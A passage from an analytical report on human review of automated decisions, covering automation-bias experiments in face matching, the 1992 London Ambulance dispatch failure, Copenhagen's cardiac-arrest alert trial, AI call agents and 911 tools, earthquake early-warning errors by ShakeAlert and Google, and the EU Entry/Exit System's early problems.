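One possible remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested this with 129 online participants in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each pair of faces stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's. When the system was wrong, many participants abandoned a correct first answer, and their accuracy on those pairs fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level.

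Everyone in that experiment judged first, so it can't show whether judging first helped. Zana Buçinca and colleagues did vary the procedure in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from software. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and a border officer with a long queue would probably dislike them too.

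The most promising way to check machine decisions keeps the human and machine judgements separate to the end. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent answers from people and algorithms gave better results than either achieved alone. An agency could keep the judgements separate by having the officer record an answer without seeing the machine's, then sending every disagreement to a colleague who sees neither answer.

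Displaying the software's confidence has mixed effects. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, including 16 impostor pairs. Two groups had help from a real algorithm that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw its similarity score, and the other, of 56, saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both improved by about the same amount, but nobody in either group reached 100%, although copying the algorithm would have achieved it. The group that saw only verdicts leaned more towards "match" and missed more impostors than the group that saw scores. A third group, which had no software, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict-only group, so the score seems to have counteracted a bias that the rarity of impostors had created.

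A confidence score helps only if it is informative. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a criminal's face with three candidates from a supposed database search. The researchers assigned the confidence scores at random, but participants still thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the criminal. An officer cannot easily tell whether a high score is a mistake by the software.

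Explanations can make people less likely to catch a machine's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept the system's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. A fluent explanation from a language model could have the same effect.

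Training has a poor record too. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a course on comparing faces feature by feature, yet they did no better than students. Feedback on each answer has produced modest gains in ordinary face matching, but Weatherford and colleagues report that it made people worse at catching rare fakes. Neither warnings about errors nor short bursts of frequent fakes solved the problem.

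Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Their position was fairly similar to that of a visa officer who reads a model's summary of a file, although the doctors were judging cases in their own field.

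Choosing the right people improved results much more than training them did. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on a test modelled on passport searches. Trained forensic examiners scored 69% and students 46%. The group of super-recognisers was small, but the gap is large and such tests are cheap to run. Even the super-recognisers got about a quarter of the test wrong, so selection reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

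Accountability can help, depending on what people must answer for. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students doing simulated flight tasks made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. If an agency requires written reasons only when officers reject a recommendation, and lets them accept one with a single click, it makes them answer for disagreeing with the machine instead.

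### How closely the experiments resemble real work

White and colleagues' first test most closely resembles work at a border desk, because it used working officers and live people. Most participants in the other experiments were students or online volunteers, for whom mistakes had few consequences. The newest experiments have the same weakness. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the Italian police's face-search screen but tested it on 180 untrained people, who had to memorise a face and look for it among 50 others. When the face was absent, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several candidates together rather than one at a time. Police officers can keep the suspect's picture in view, so the result may not apply to them.

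The laboratory results are probably too optimistic in some respects, because participants worked for only 20 or 30 minutes on one pair at a time, while Fysh and Bindemann say that an officer may have to monitor up to seven gates at once. But border officers also have advantages that the participants lacked, since they can ask questions, examine the passport, notice nervous behaviour and call a colleague. An officer who only watches a screen can do few of these things, so the experiments are a better guide to how well officers monitor gates than to how well they handle referrals.

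Tests with photographs are a poor guide to emergency control rooms, where a dispatcher listens to a frightened caller and has to act before anyone knows the right answer. A Danish trial of software designed to recognise cardiac arrests during emergency calls is more relevant.

### Does human review add accuracy or move the blame?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't do the job these policies give them. In his view, the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause. He would require agencies to show that human oversight works before relying on it. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about good design, but they warn that oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

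The case for accuracy depends partly on arithmetic. A reviewer corrects some of the machine's mistakes and overturns some of its correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

**share of mistakes caught × machine's error rate > share of correct decisions overturned × machine's accuracy**

If software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions removes 50 errors and adds 198. She would reduce the total number of errors only if she overturned fewer than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. The participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment overturned a far larger share.

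Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did produce gains when the people were better than the AI to begin with. Human review therefore makes most sense where the officer knows something the software doesn't, such as that a traveller's settled-status record is out of date, and least where the officer looks at the same two photographs as a more accurate algorithm.

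Counting errors equally can also be misleading. If overturning a correct match means two minutes of questions for a traveller, an agency could reasonably accept many such errors to catch one false match that would have led to a wrongful detention. This justifies review only if the reviewer catches a useful share of the serious mistakes, which the agency can check with hidden test cases.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about blame, because they measured accuracy, not whom an agency or court held responsible afterwards. But they do support part of Green's argument, because if even trained people miss the machine's mistakes under good conditions, it is unfair to blame an officer who had two minutes and a red flag on the screen.

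## Emergency calls, dispatch and public warnings: trials and operating records

Dispatchers have less time than border officers to check software they doubt, because a patient is waiting for help. Emergency services have tried several ways of dividing the work between people and software, from software that only advises a dispatcher to warnings sent without a person deciding to send them.

### London, October 1992

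The London Ambulance Service bought a computer-aided dispatch system to track its ambulances by radio, choose the most suitable one for each call and send the details straight to the crew, in most cases without human intervention. For some months staff used it alongside paper printouts of each incident, and an allocator for each of three districts could correct a vehicle's status or overrule the computer's choice. At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October the service stopped using paper, rearranged the control room, merged the districts and told staff to send only the ambulances that the computer proposed.

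South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the dispatch software needed nearly perfect information about each ambulance's location and availability. Crews reported their status using buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Some hit the wrong button under pressure, some drove through places with no radio coverage, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

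Suppose an ambulance finishes a job in Camden and the message that it is free gets lost. The computer still lists that ambulance as busy, so it sends one from farther away to the next patient in Camden. The second crew spends longer on the road and is unavailable to patients near its own station. The computer also puts the finished job back on the list of incidents needing attention and sends staff an "exception message" so they can sort out the inconsistency.

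Staff could keep up with these exception messages on a quiet morning, but not as calls increased. Unanswered messages generated more messages, the growing lists slowed the computer, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the whole queue to speed the system up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. People still waiting rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and by then the average call rang for about ten minutes before anyone answered. Crews who arrived late met angry relatives, and the crews' frustration may have made them less careful with the buttons, which put still more errors into the computer. Some incidents got more than one ambulance while other patients waited several hours, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

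At the time, Tech Monitor reported that the crash followed 600 extra calls on top of the usual 2,300 or so. The inquiry found that the failure itself caused most of the extra calls. Ambulances carried fewer patients than the October average on both days, and the number of calls, adjusted for repeat calls, was only 6% above average.

The inquiry concluded that the computer did what its designers intended on those two days, and that the design was at fault. The computer did crash on 4 November, after staff had gone back to printing incidents on paper. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in a piece of code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out, until none remained. The backup server didn't take over because nobody had tested it with the printers attached. A daily check could easily miss this gradual loss of memory, since the system worked normally until the night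 it crashed.

The inquiry mostly criticised management. Managers had set an impossible timetable, ignored warnings about it, hired a small software company with no experience of such systems and introduced everything in one step. They went live with 81 known faults, including two classed as severe, which the service was supposed to fix first. They also repeatedly accused ambulance crews of deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought that deliberate misuse, if it happened, was only one of many causes. The crews were in much the same position as the operators in Elish's accident cases, who took the blame for systems that others had designed.

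News reports had suggested that the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union stated that patients had died because of it. The inquiry replied that only a coroner could decide that, and that coroners had not found the service to blame for a death in any of the 26 cases they had considered since November 1991. A Middlesex University web page on software failures nevertheless lists "loss of life" as the effect. The coroners' findings don't prove that nobody died because of the delays, since it is hard to show that an earlier ambulance would have saved a particular patient. There is good evidence of long delays and distress, but none for any specific number of deaths.

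The inquiry recommended adding automation in stages. It said automation should "assist rather than replace the human operators" until the software was better and the data on vehicles nearly perfect. Even well-prepared services need a way to work without the computer. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) records that the same service lost its dispatch system again that day, though by then it had extensive plans for IT failures.

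### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested software that assists dispatchers in the way the London inquiry had in mind. Someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions immediately. A dispatcher can talk the caller through them, but must first recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

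*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of the software, which monitored each emergency call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen, but it could not send help itself. The dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, had seconds to decide, while still talking to the caller, whether to ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board.

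Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software flagged 5,242 calls that were eligible for the trial. It showed dispatchers the alert for some of these calls, chosen at random, and hid it for the rest. The researchers checked the calls against Denmark's register of cardiac arrests and excluded 4,588, nearly all because there had been no cardiac arrest, which left 654 confirmed cases. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

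The software itself found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. The table covers all 169,049 calls that it processed, including 1,110 cardiac arrests.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

One reason the alerts didn't help more is that there was little room for improvement. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers working without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests among these. The trial was designed to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. A rough calculation from the results suggests that the true effect could range from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. The trial is therefore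 weak evidence that alerts are useless, although people often cite such results to show that they are.

Dispatchers also seem to have given the alerts little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. On average they recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after an alert that was hidden from them, and they missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. Giving the alerts little weight was fairly reasonable, since more than four in five were false and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool gave no reasons for them. Because the same dispatchers handled calls with visible and hidden alerts, they may also have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising cardiac arrests without them.

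Blomberg and colleagues suggest more training and fewer false alerts. Reducing false alerts seems better, because training achieved little in the face-matching experiments. Dispatchers could instead follow every alert. Across both groups, this would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra cardiac arrest. Total emergency dispatches would have risen by only 2.7%, which a service with spare ambulances might well accept. On a night like London's in 1992, the service would have had to divert those ambulances from other patients.

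No service could rely on this software alone. It missed 15% of cardiac arrests, and because its servers were too small, it didn't process about a quarter of the calls.

The software recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests in an earlier study of recorded calls and a similar 85.0% in live calls, but the trial did not show a benefit to callers. Newer research showing that a language model sorts written or recorded emergencies correctly would likewise not establish that it helps callers. A dispatch centre would have to compare what happens to callers with and without the model.

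### Call agents on non-emergency lines

Call agents do more than the Danish software, because they speak to the caller and can finish a call without any dispatcher hearing it. The main danger is that someone calls the wrong line about an emergency and the agent doesn't recognise it as one.

*Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes an early system in Arlington that compared the caller's words with a list of phrases for each common request. If it found a match, it offered to text the caller a link to the relevant information. Callers could opt out at several points, but then joined the non-emergency queue. The centre first used the system during a severe windstorm. Storm calls suit such a system because so many are alike, but someone who rings about a fallen tree may also have a live cable in the garden or a neighbour trapped in a car.

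Newer agents hold a conversation with callers. SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024), a presentation from the dispatch centre for Snohomish County in Washington State, says that its agent, supplied by Aurelian, listens for signs of an emergency and sends those calls to the centre's 911 lines. This is safer than returning them to the ordinary queue. For other calls, the agent collects the details and passes them to staff as a digital "card" with a transcript. When the agent detects an emergency, the caller's location and key statements can appear on the call-taker's checklist, according to an Aurelian press release. The caller then doesn't have to repeat everything, but a misheard address would also carry over unless the call-taker checks it.

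Suppliers report that their agents handle a large share of calls. Aurelian says that its agent automates 70% of non-emergency calls and saves dispatchers three hours a day. Aurelian's *Refocusing on priorities by automating non-emergency calls* reports that only 20% of 15,000 callers to one centre, MACC 911, spoke to a person. The company says the calls that reached a person involved matters that an AI shouldn't handle, such as domestic violence, sexual assault and crimes in progress. Motorola Solutions, which presents the San Diego sheriff's agent as its own product, claims a "deflection rate" of 71%.

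These claims are hard to check. Motorola Solutions gives San Diego's volume as 250,000 non-emergency calls a year, while GovTech reports up to 400,000. A "deflected" call could be one that the agent resolved or one that it sent to another agency. Some dispatch centres also repeat figures from elsewhere. Before its own agent had answered any calls, SECOMM, another Washington centre, told residents in a notice titled *Aurelian Call Assistant* that similar agencies automated about 74% of non-emergency calls.

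Fairfax County (2025) reported that just over 30% of calls to its non-emergency line in 2024 were simple questions or requests for information. If other places are similar, an agent that completes 70% of calls must also be taking many reports of incidents such as thefts and disturbances, which are more likely than questions about opening hours to turn out to be emergencies.

None of the figures measures how many emergencies an agent missed. Suppose a centre's agent answers 100,000 calls a year and completes 70,000 without a dispatcher. If one call in 500 is really an emergency and the agent recognises 95% of these 200, ten people a year need urgent help and don't get it from that call. Making the agent perfect would barely change the supplier's headline figure, because the share of calls it completed would fall only from 70% to 69.99%.

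Reviewing a random sample of calls can leave many missed emergencies undetected. If a supervisor at this centre reviewed 300 completed calls at random and found no missed emergencies, she could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%, which would still allow for about 700 among the 70,000 calls. She would learn more by looking for people who rang 911 soon after the agent had finished with them, and by having actors make test calls in which the right answer is known. She would also need the recordings, because if the agent mishears a word, the transcript will contain the same mistake and may look sensible.

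Test calls matter most for people whom speech software understands poorly. Tyler warns that call agents may fail to understand strong accents and dialects, or unusual pitch and articulation. Aurelian says in a press release that its agent supports more than 35 languages, but that doesn't show how accurately the agent understands each one, especially when a caller is frightened or switching between two. Slurred speech is a particular problem because it can be a symptom of a stroke. Transferring every caller the agent can't understand would protect these people, but dispatchers would have more work and the agent would handle a smaller share of calls.

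The Oregon dispatch centre that tested the call agent Ava serves 32 agencies. Its manager told Norcross that the centre would extend Ava to all its non-emergency numbers if the test proved beneficial. That decision depends largely on what the centre counts as a benefit. Shorter waits help callers and are easy to measure, but they don't show whether Ava sent the right callers to a person.

### One question about a crash in New Orleans

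The software that answers some 911 calls in New Orleans has a much narrower job. A single car crash can bring dozens of calls from passing drivers, and those calls may delay someone reporting a different emergency. Duplicate calls also made the overload in London worse in 1992.

When all operators are busy, the tool asks people calling from within 200 metres of a reported crash whether they are ringing about it. Anyone who answers with something other than "yes", in any language, goes back to the queue for a human operator. The tool tells those who say "yes" that the centre knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report. Otherwise, they may hang up. The centre logs and records every call.

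The city's emergency communications district had used the tool for two years, and only for these crash calls, but early reports made its role sound much larger. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), a Shreveport Times story of 28 July 2026 whose full headline ended "instead of a human", described the tool as new and under test. The district called the article "highly inaccurate", according to *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026). On 10 August the newspaper updated its story with the conditions and a new headline about "limited AI use".

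This design is good in several ways. The software doesn't judge how serious a call is, and it passes callers who are silent, confused or give an unexpected answer to a person. Without it, these callers would wait in a queue anyway, because every operator is busy. Still, a caller can say "yes" by mistake. Suppose a second crash happens a block from the first. A witness hears "Are you calling about the accident at Canal Street?", says yes, learns that help is on the way and hangs up. Nobody sends an ambulance to the second crash. A caller injured in that crash is safer, because the message tells people who were involved to stay on the line.

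The same crash can also get worse, and a driver who sees smoke from one of the cars might assume the centre already knows. The follow-up message works only if callers can tell what counts as new information, and they can't know what earlier callers said. The district calls the tool a success, but a count of shortened calls wouldn't reveal these cases. The district could learn more by listening to recordings of callers who said "yes" and hung up shortly before someone reported a separate emergency nearby.

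The risk would increase if other centres used the same method for larger incidents. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes software that finds clusters of calls about an incident such as a building collapse. Many of those callers would truthfully say they were ringing about the collapse, and one of them might be the only person who knows where someone is trapped.

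### Earthquake warnings that nobody approves

In Copenhagen and New Orleans, a person is still available within seconds or minutes, but earthquake warnings leave no time for a person to step in. Sensors near the source detect the first, faster waves, and software warns people farther away before the slower, more damaging ones arrive.

In December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for an earthquake in Nevada that never happened. According to the automatic record (ShakeAlert, 2025), the system predicted that shaking would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message, Reno after 12 and South Lake Tahoe after 15. If the earthquake had been real and a seismologist had taken half a minute to check the data before sending the warning, it would have come too late for all three.

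The software sends an alert only after at least four sensors detect shaking, FOX 5 DC reports. This is good protection if the sensors fail independently. If each of four sensors has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment, the chance that all four are wrong together is one in a trillion. But if three of them send their data through the same faulty link, one failure can produce three false readings, and the chance rises to about one in a million. Three of the five stations behind the Nevada alert had malfunctioning communications, so the software may have counted one fault as several separate detections.

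The automatic record also lists no reporting stations within 100 kilometres of the supposed epicentre. A real earthquake of magnitude 5.9 should shake the nearest instruments first and hardest. The record is provisional, but it suggests that warning systems could guard against false alarms by treating a lack of reports from nearby stations as evidence that there was no earthquake.

The alert reached phones as far away as San Francisco, but nobody has published a reliable count of the people who received it. *Trump administration's disaster strategy* (2025), a statement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom attacking federal cuts to disaster agencies, put the number in the "millions". The Interior Department replied that the cause was purely technical, according to Graff's *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025). Both could be partly right, since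 a faulty seismometer is a technical problem and a staff shortage could still delay its repair, but the published findings don't settle this.

The USGS quickly cancelled the warning. Scientists then disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated, and in January the USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers. Disconnecting stations prevents a repeat but could delay the warning of a real earthquake in Nevada. A project scientist told Graff that this was ShakeAlert's first false warning since public alerts began in October 2019. One false alert in about six years is a good record, although the system's operations lead told the broadcaster KQED that it has sometimes warned too many people during real earthquakes.

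### Google's missed warning in Turkey

Google's earthquake system made the opposite mistake in Turkey in 2023, with much more at stake. When motion sensors in many stationary Android phones in one area detect shaking, Google's server estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and sends one of two alerts. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action", for strong shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

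At 4:17 am on 6 February 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck south-eastern Turkey. Google's alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the real earthquake released tens of thousands of times more energy than the estimate implied. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, about ten million people within 98 miles (158 kilometres) could have received a "Take Action" alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, but Google sent only 469. Most people were probably asleep, and the system's quieter alert wouldn't have woken them. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one later in the day.

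| Event | "Take Action" alerts | "Be Aware" alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, as it happened | 469 | About 500,000 |
| Second earthquake, as it happened | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, simulated with the revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

Nobody knows how many lives the missing alerts would have saved. Thirty-five seconds is enough time to get under a table but often not to leave a block of flats, and many of the buildings collapsed. Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithm, which they changed before running the simulation in the last row. That result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the right answer when they made the changes, so it can't show how the system will handle the next very large earthquake.

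Later earthquakes are a fairer test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. The system detected it in just over five seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with 90% true positives and 99% precision. People who felt only weak shaking had a median warning of 56 seconds, but those near the source had less. The system performed strongly, but the team behind it carried out the evaluation, and the earthquake was much smaller than the one the system had misjudged.

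Averages can also hide this kind of failure. Stogaitis (2025), a Google engineer, reports in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the median mostly reflects events that threaten few people. A system with a low median error could still be wrong by three points in an earthquake that kills thousands.

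### A false alarm compared with silence

The right threshold for an automatic warning depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that an earthquake is real, a warning is worth sending when

**p × harm that the warning would prevent > (1 − p) × harm from a false alarm**

Suppose that a warning before a real earthquake prevents 99 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. The system should then send a warning whenever the probability of an earthquake is above 1%. However, nearly all the warnings sent close to that threshold would be false, and people would learn to ignore them. If only half as many took cover, each warning before a real earthquake would prevent half as much harm, and the threshold would rise to about 2%. A false alarm therefore causes harm beyond the fright and falls on the day, because it can make people less likely to respond to the next real warning.

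How much trust people lose is uncertain. Stogaitis reports that 79% of people who got an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. That suggests people tolerate such alerts fairly well, but most of these respondents had been warned about a real earthquake nearby. Google also put the survey inside its alerts, so the millions in Turkey who never got one couldn't answer it.

Of the roughly 1,300 events for which Google sent earthquake alerts, only three were false alarms, according to Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*. In one of them, a different warning system had made many phones vibrate at once. On 14 February 2025 Google also warned people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro about earthquakes off the Brazilian coast, but seismologists found no trace of any, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced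 by Google* (2025). Google apologised and switched the system off in Brazil, 9to5Google reported. This posed little risk because strong earthquakes are rare in Brazil, but switching the system off in Turkey after a false alarm would leave millions of people without a warning they may need.

False alarms are also easier to notice than missed warnings. Everyone who gets a false alarm knows about it within minutes, and five members of Congress wrote to the director of the USGS a week after the Nevada alert. People who get no warning may not know that one was possible. BBC reporters spent months looking for someone in the Turkish earthquake zone who had received a "Take Action" alert before the first earthquake, and found nobody. Google had told them that the system "performed well", and took more than two years to publish the details. An organisation that hears far more about false alarms than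 about missed warnings may set its system to send too few alerts.

Google describes its system as a supplement to national ones, but many of the 98 countries it covers have no other. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, told the BBC he worries that governments might not build their own systems because Google already provides one. To decide sensibly, governments would need to know how often Google's system fails in large earthquakes, and at present they depend mainly on Google for that information.

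## Border databases and gates: official figures and audits

A wrong entry in a border database can go unnoticed for months and then stop a traveller on a later trip, whereas a false earthquake alert is over within minutes. Governments regularly publish figures about these databases, mostly counts of crossings and refusals. Regulators and inspectors have less often examined whether the records are accurate and whether anyone can correct them.

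### How the Entry/Exit System counts days

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors to 29 European countries. On a first visit, a kiosk or an officer reads the passport, photographs the traveller's face and takes fingerprints, and the system opens a file. At each later crossing, the system compares the traveller's face and fingerprints with that file, according to the European Commission, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks*. It also records the date of each entry and exit.

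These visitors may spend up to 90 days in the Schengen area in any period of 180 days, and the software keeps count:

**days left = 90 − days spent in the area during the last 180 days**

Suppose a Canadian visits Lisbon from 1 to 5 May. The days of arrival and departure both count, so she has used five of her 90 days. If the Entry/Exit System (EES) doesn't record her departure, it keeps counting as though she were still in Portugal, and from 30 July she appears to have overstayed. The EES Regulation requires the system to find entries with no recorded exit once the permitted stay has ended, and to list them for national authorities. The software therefore flags apparent overstayers, and an officer decides what to do about them, often with a long queue waiting.

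The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) started on 12 October 2025. Border authorities registered about 10% of eligible travellers at first, at least 35% from 9 January 2026 and 50% from 10 March, according to IMI Daily's *EU’s Entry/Exit System Catches 4,000 Overstayers in First Four Months*. The system has been fully operational since 10 April 2026, according to Wahl (2026), *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*. During the phased start, many travellers had only an entry or only an exit on file, so EU law required authorities to disregard the software's count.

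### What the refusal figures mean

By 21 August 2026 the EES had registered more than 160 million entries and exits and more than 50,000 refusals of entry, including over 1,500 on security grounds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026).

eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EES, lists 19,985 refusals between January and March in its *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026). A refusal isn't an error, and often the software didn't cause it. The most common reason, in 7,202 cases, was that travellers hadn't justified the purpose and conditions of their stay. Officers judge this by asking questions, as they did before the EES, so the total is a poor measure of what the system has added. The system has had some successes. In Romania, biometric checks exposed a traveller who was using two identities and whom other countries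 had already refused, and Wahl thinks the case would probably have gone undetected without the EES.

Another 4,353 refusals concerned people who had already used up their three months. A counting error would do the most damage in this category, and these refusals date from the months when authorities were supposed to ignore the software's count. Officers could still add up passport stamps, so they may well have been right, but eu-LISA doesn't say how they reached their totals. eu-LISA's *EES 2025 report* (2026) attributes 1,443 of the 2,052 refusals on this ground in 2025 to Poland, which may reflect where the system was running as much as where people overstay. News reports have called everyone in this category an overstayer, but The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* notes that some may have used exactly 90 days and had none left for another trip.

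Neither eu-LISA report gives an error rate or the number of overstayers. The agency is due to publish overstayer figures for the period since 10 April, but these may include people who left without their exit being recorded, because they look the same in the database as people who never left. Checking a sample of airline passenger lists against recorded exits would help separate the two groups.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. If half of the 160 million crossings were exits and the system failed to record one exit in every 10,000, about 8,000 people would wrongly appear to still be in the area.

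### The identical twins

In late May 2026, border police in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, told a British woman who was about to fly home that she was in the Schengen area illegally. They said the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) had no record of her leaving after a trip to Amsterdam. Her identical twin had made that trip. The Council of the EU's *Entry/Exit System* describes the tracking of overstays as one of the system's benefits, but this case shows that it can lead police to accuse the wrong person.

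The details come from 24hod.sk's *Nový systém digitálnych hraníc mal priniesť lepšie cestovanie* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Niovi Vavoula, a cyber policy expert at the University of Luxembourg, thinks the first mistake was probably a faulty record of the sister's exit from Amsterdam, two days after the EES became fully operational. That mistake made the sister look like an overstayer but had not yet harmed anyone.

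The second mistake happened in Cluj, where the system seems to have linked the traveller to her sister's file because their faces were almost identical. NIST had already found in tests that twins can cause false matches. According to Vavoula, the officers then relied on the face alone, although EES rules also require a check of fingerprints or passport data. The sisters have the same surname, date of birth and nationality, but different first names, fingerprints and passports, so the officers could have found the mistake by reading the first name in the passport.

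When the woman explained that she had a twin, the officers suspected her of lending her sister the passport. They questioned her for about 15 minutes in all before letting her fly. The harm was small, but she could name the person the system had confused her with, which someone confused with a stranger could not have done.

The Romanian border police said an internal investigation had found mistakes by staff, who had not followed procedures, and not by the system. They said the data had to be corrected afterwards, the officers had received more training, and the case was isolated. Their account explains the failure to check the passport, but not the missing exit in Amsterdam, which did not involve Romanian staff, or why the system linked the woman to her sister's file. This looks a little like Elish's moral crumple zone, since the people nearest the machine took the blame for a failure that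 began in another country. The police also can't know that the case was isolated unless everyone in the same position complains.

Fingerprints would have distinguished these sisters, but children under 12 don't have to give them, so an officer checking ten-year-old twins would have to rely on their passports.

### Queues and the return to stamps

EES checks take longer than stamping a passport. In *Warning*, an analysis for the British consumer organisation Which?, Boland says a check takes only a minute or two, but four or five flights leaving close together can bring nearly 1,000 people to passport control. Boland reports in *‘Border control chaos’* that on the first day of full operation, Palma airport had only five or six desks open to British passengers most of the time. With six desks and one minute per check, the last of 1,000 passengers would wait nearly three hours. One flight from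 Milan to Manchester left with 34 of its 156 passengers, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*.

Equipment and software have failed too. Some scanners needed up to five minutes to read a passport, according to a travel reporter cited in Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains*. Some border posts took fingerprints and photographs even though officials knew the data couldn't reach the central system, according to a Times report relayed in Antena 3's *Sistemul EES provoacă în continuare haos în aeroporturi*. The head of the Channel Tunnel's operator blamed the EU-supplied software, according to Biometric Update's *Getlink says unstable EU software could delay biometric border checks*.

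Lisbon airport suspended the EES for three months during the winter after queues passed seven hours, and officers stamped passports instead, according to Maynard's (2026) opinion article *Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One*. The suspension ended in March 2026, but Portugal's main airports can still pause the system when a queue grows too long. Brussels and Milan-Malpensa have also switched it off at times.

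EU rules allowed such partial suspensions for 90 days after full operation began and for up to 60 days more, until 6 September. Nine governments asked to keep the power after that date, and airlines, airports and the Port of Dover wanted more freedom to suspend the system during the summer. The Commission refused because only about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points were in difficulty and a suspension could disrupt the calculation of permitted stays, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, insisted that the system works well and blamed the difficulties mostly on staff shortages and inadequate airports.

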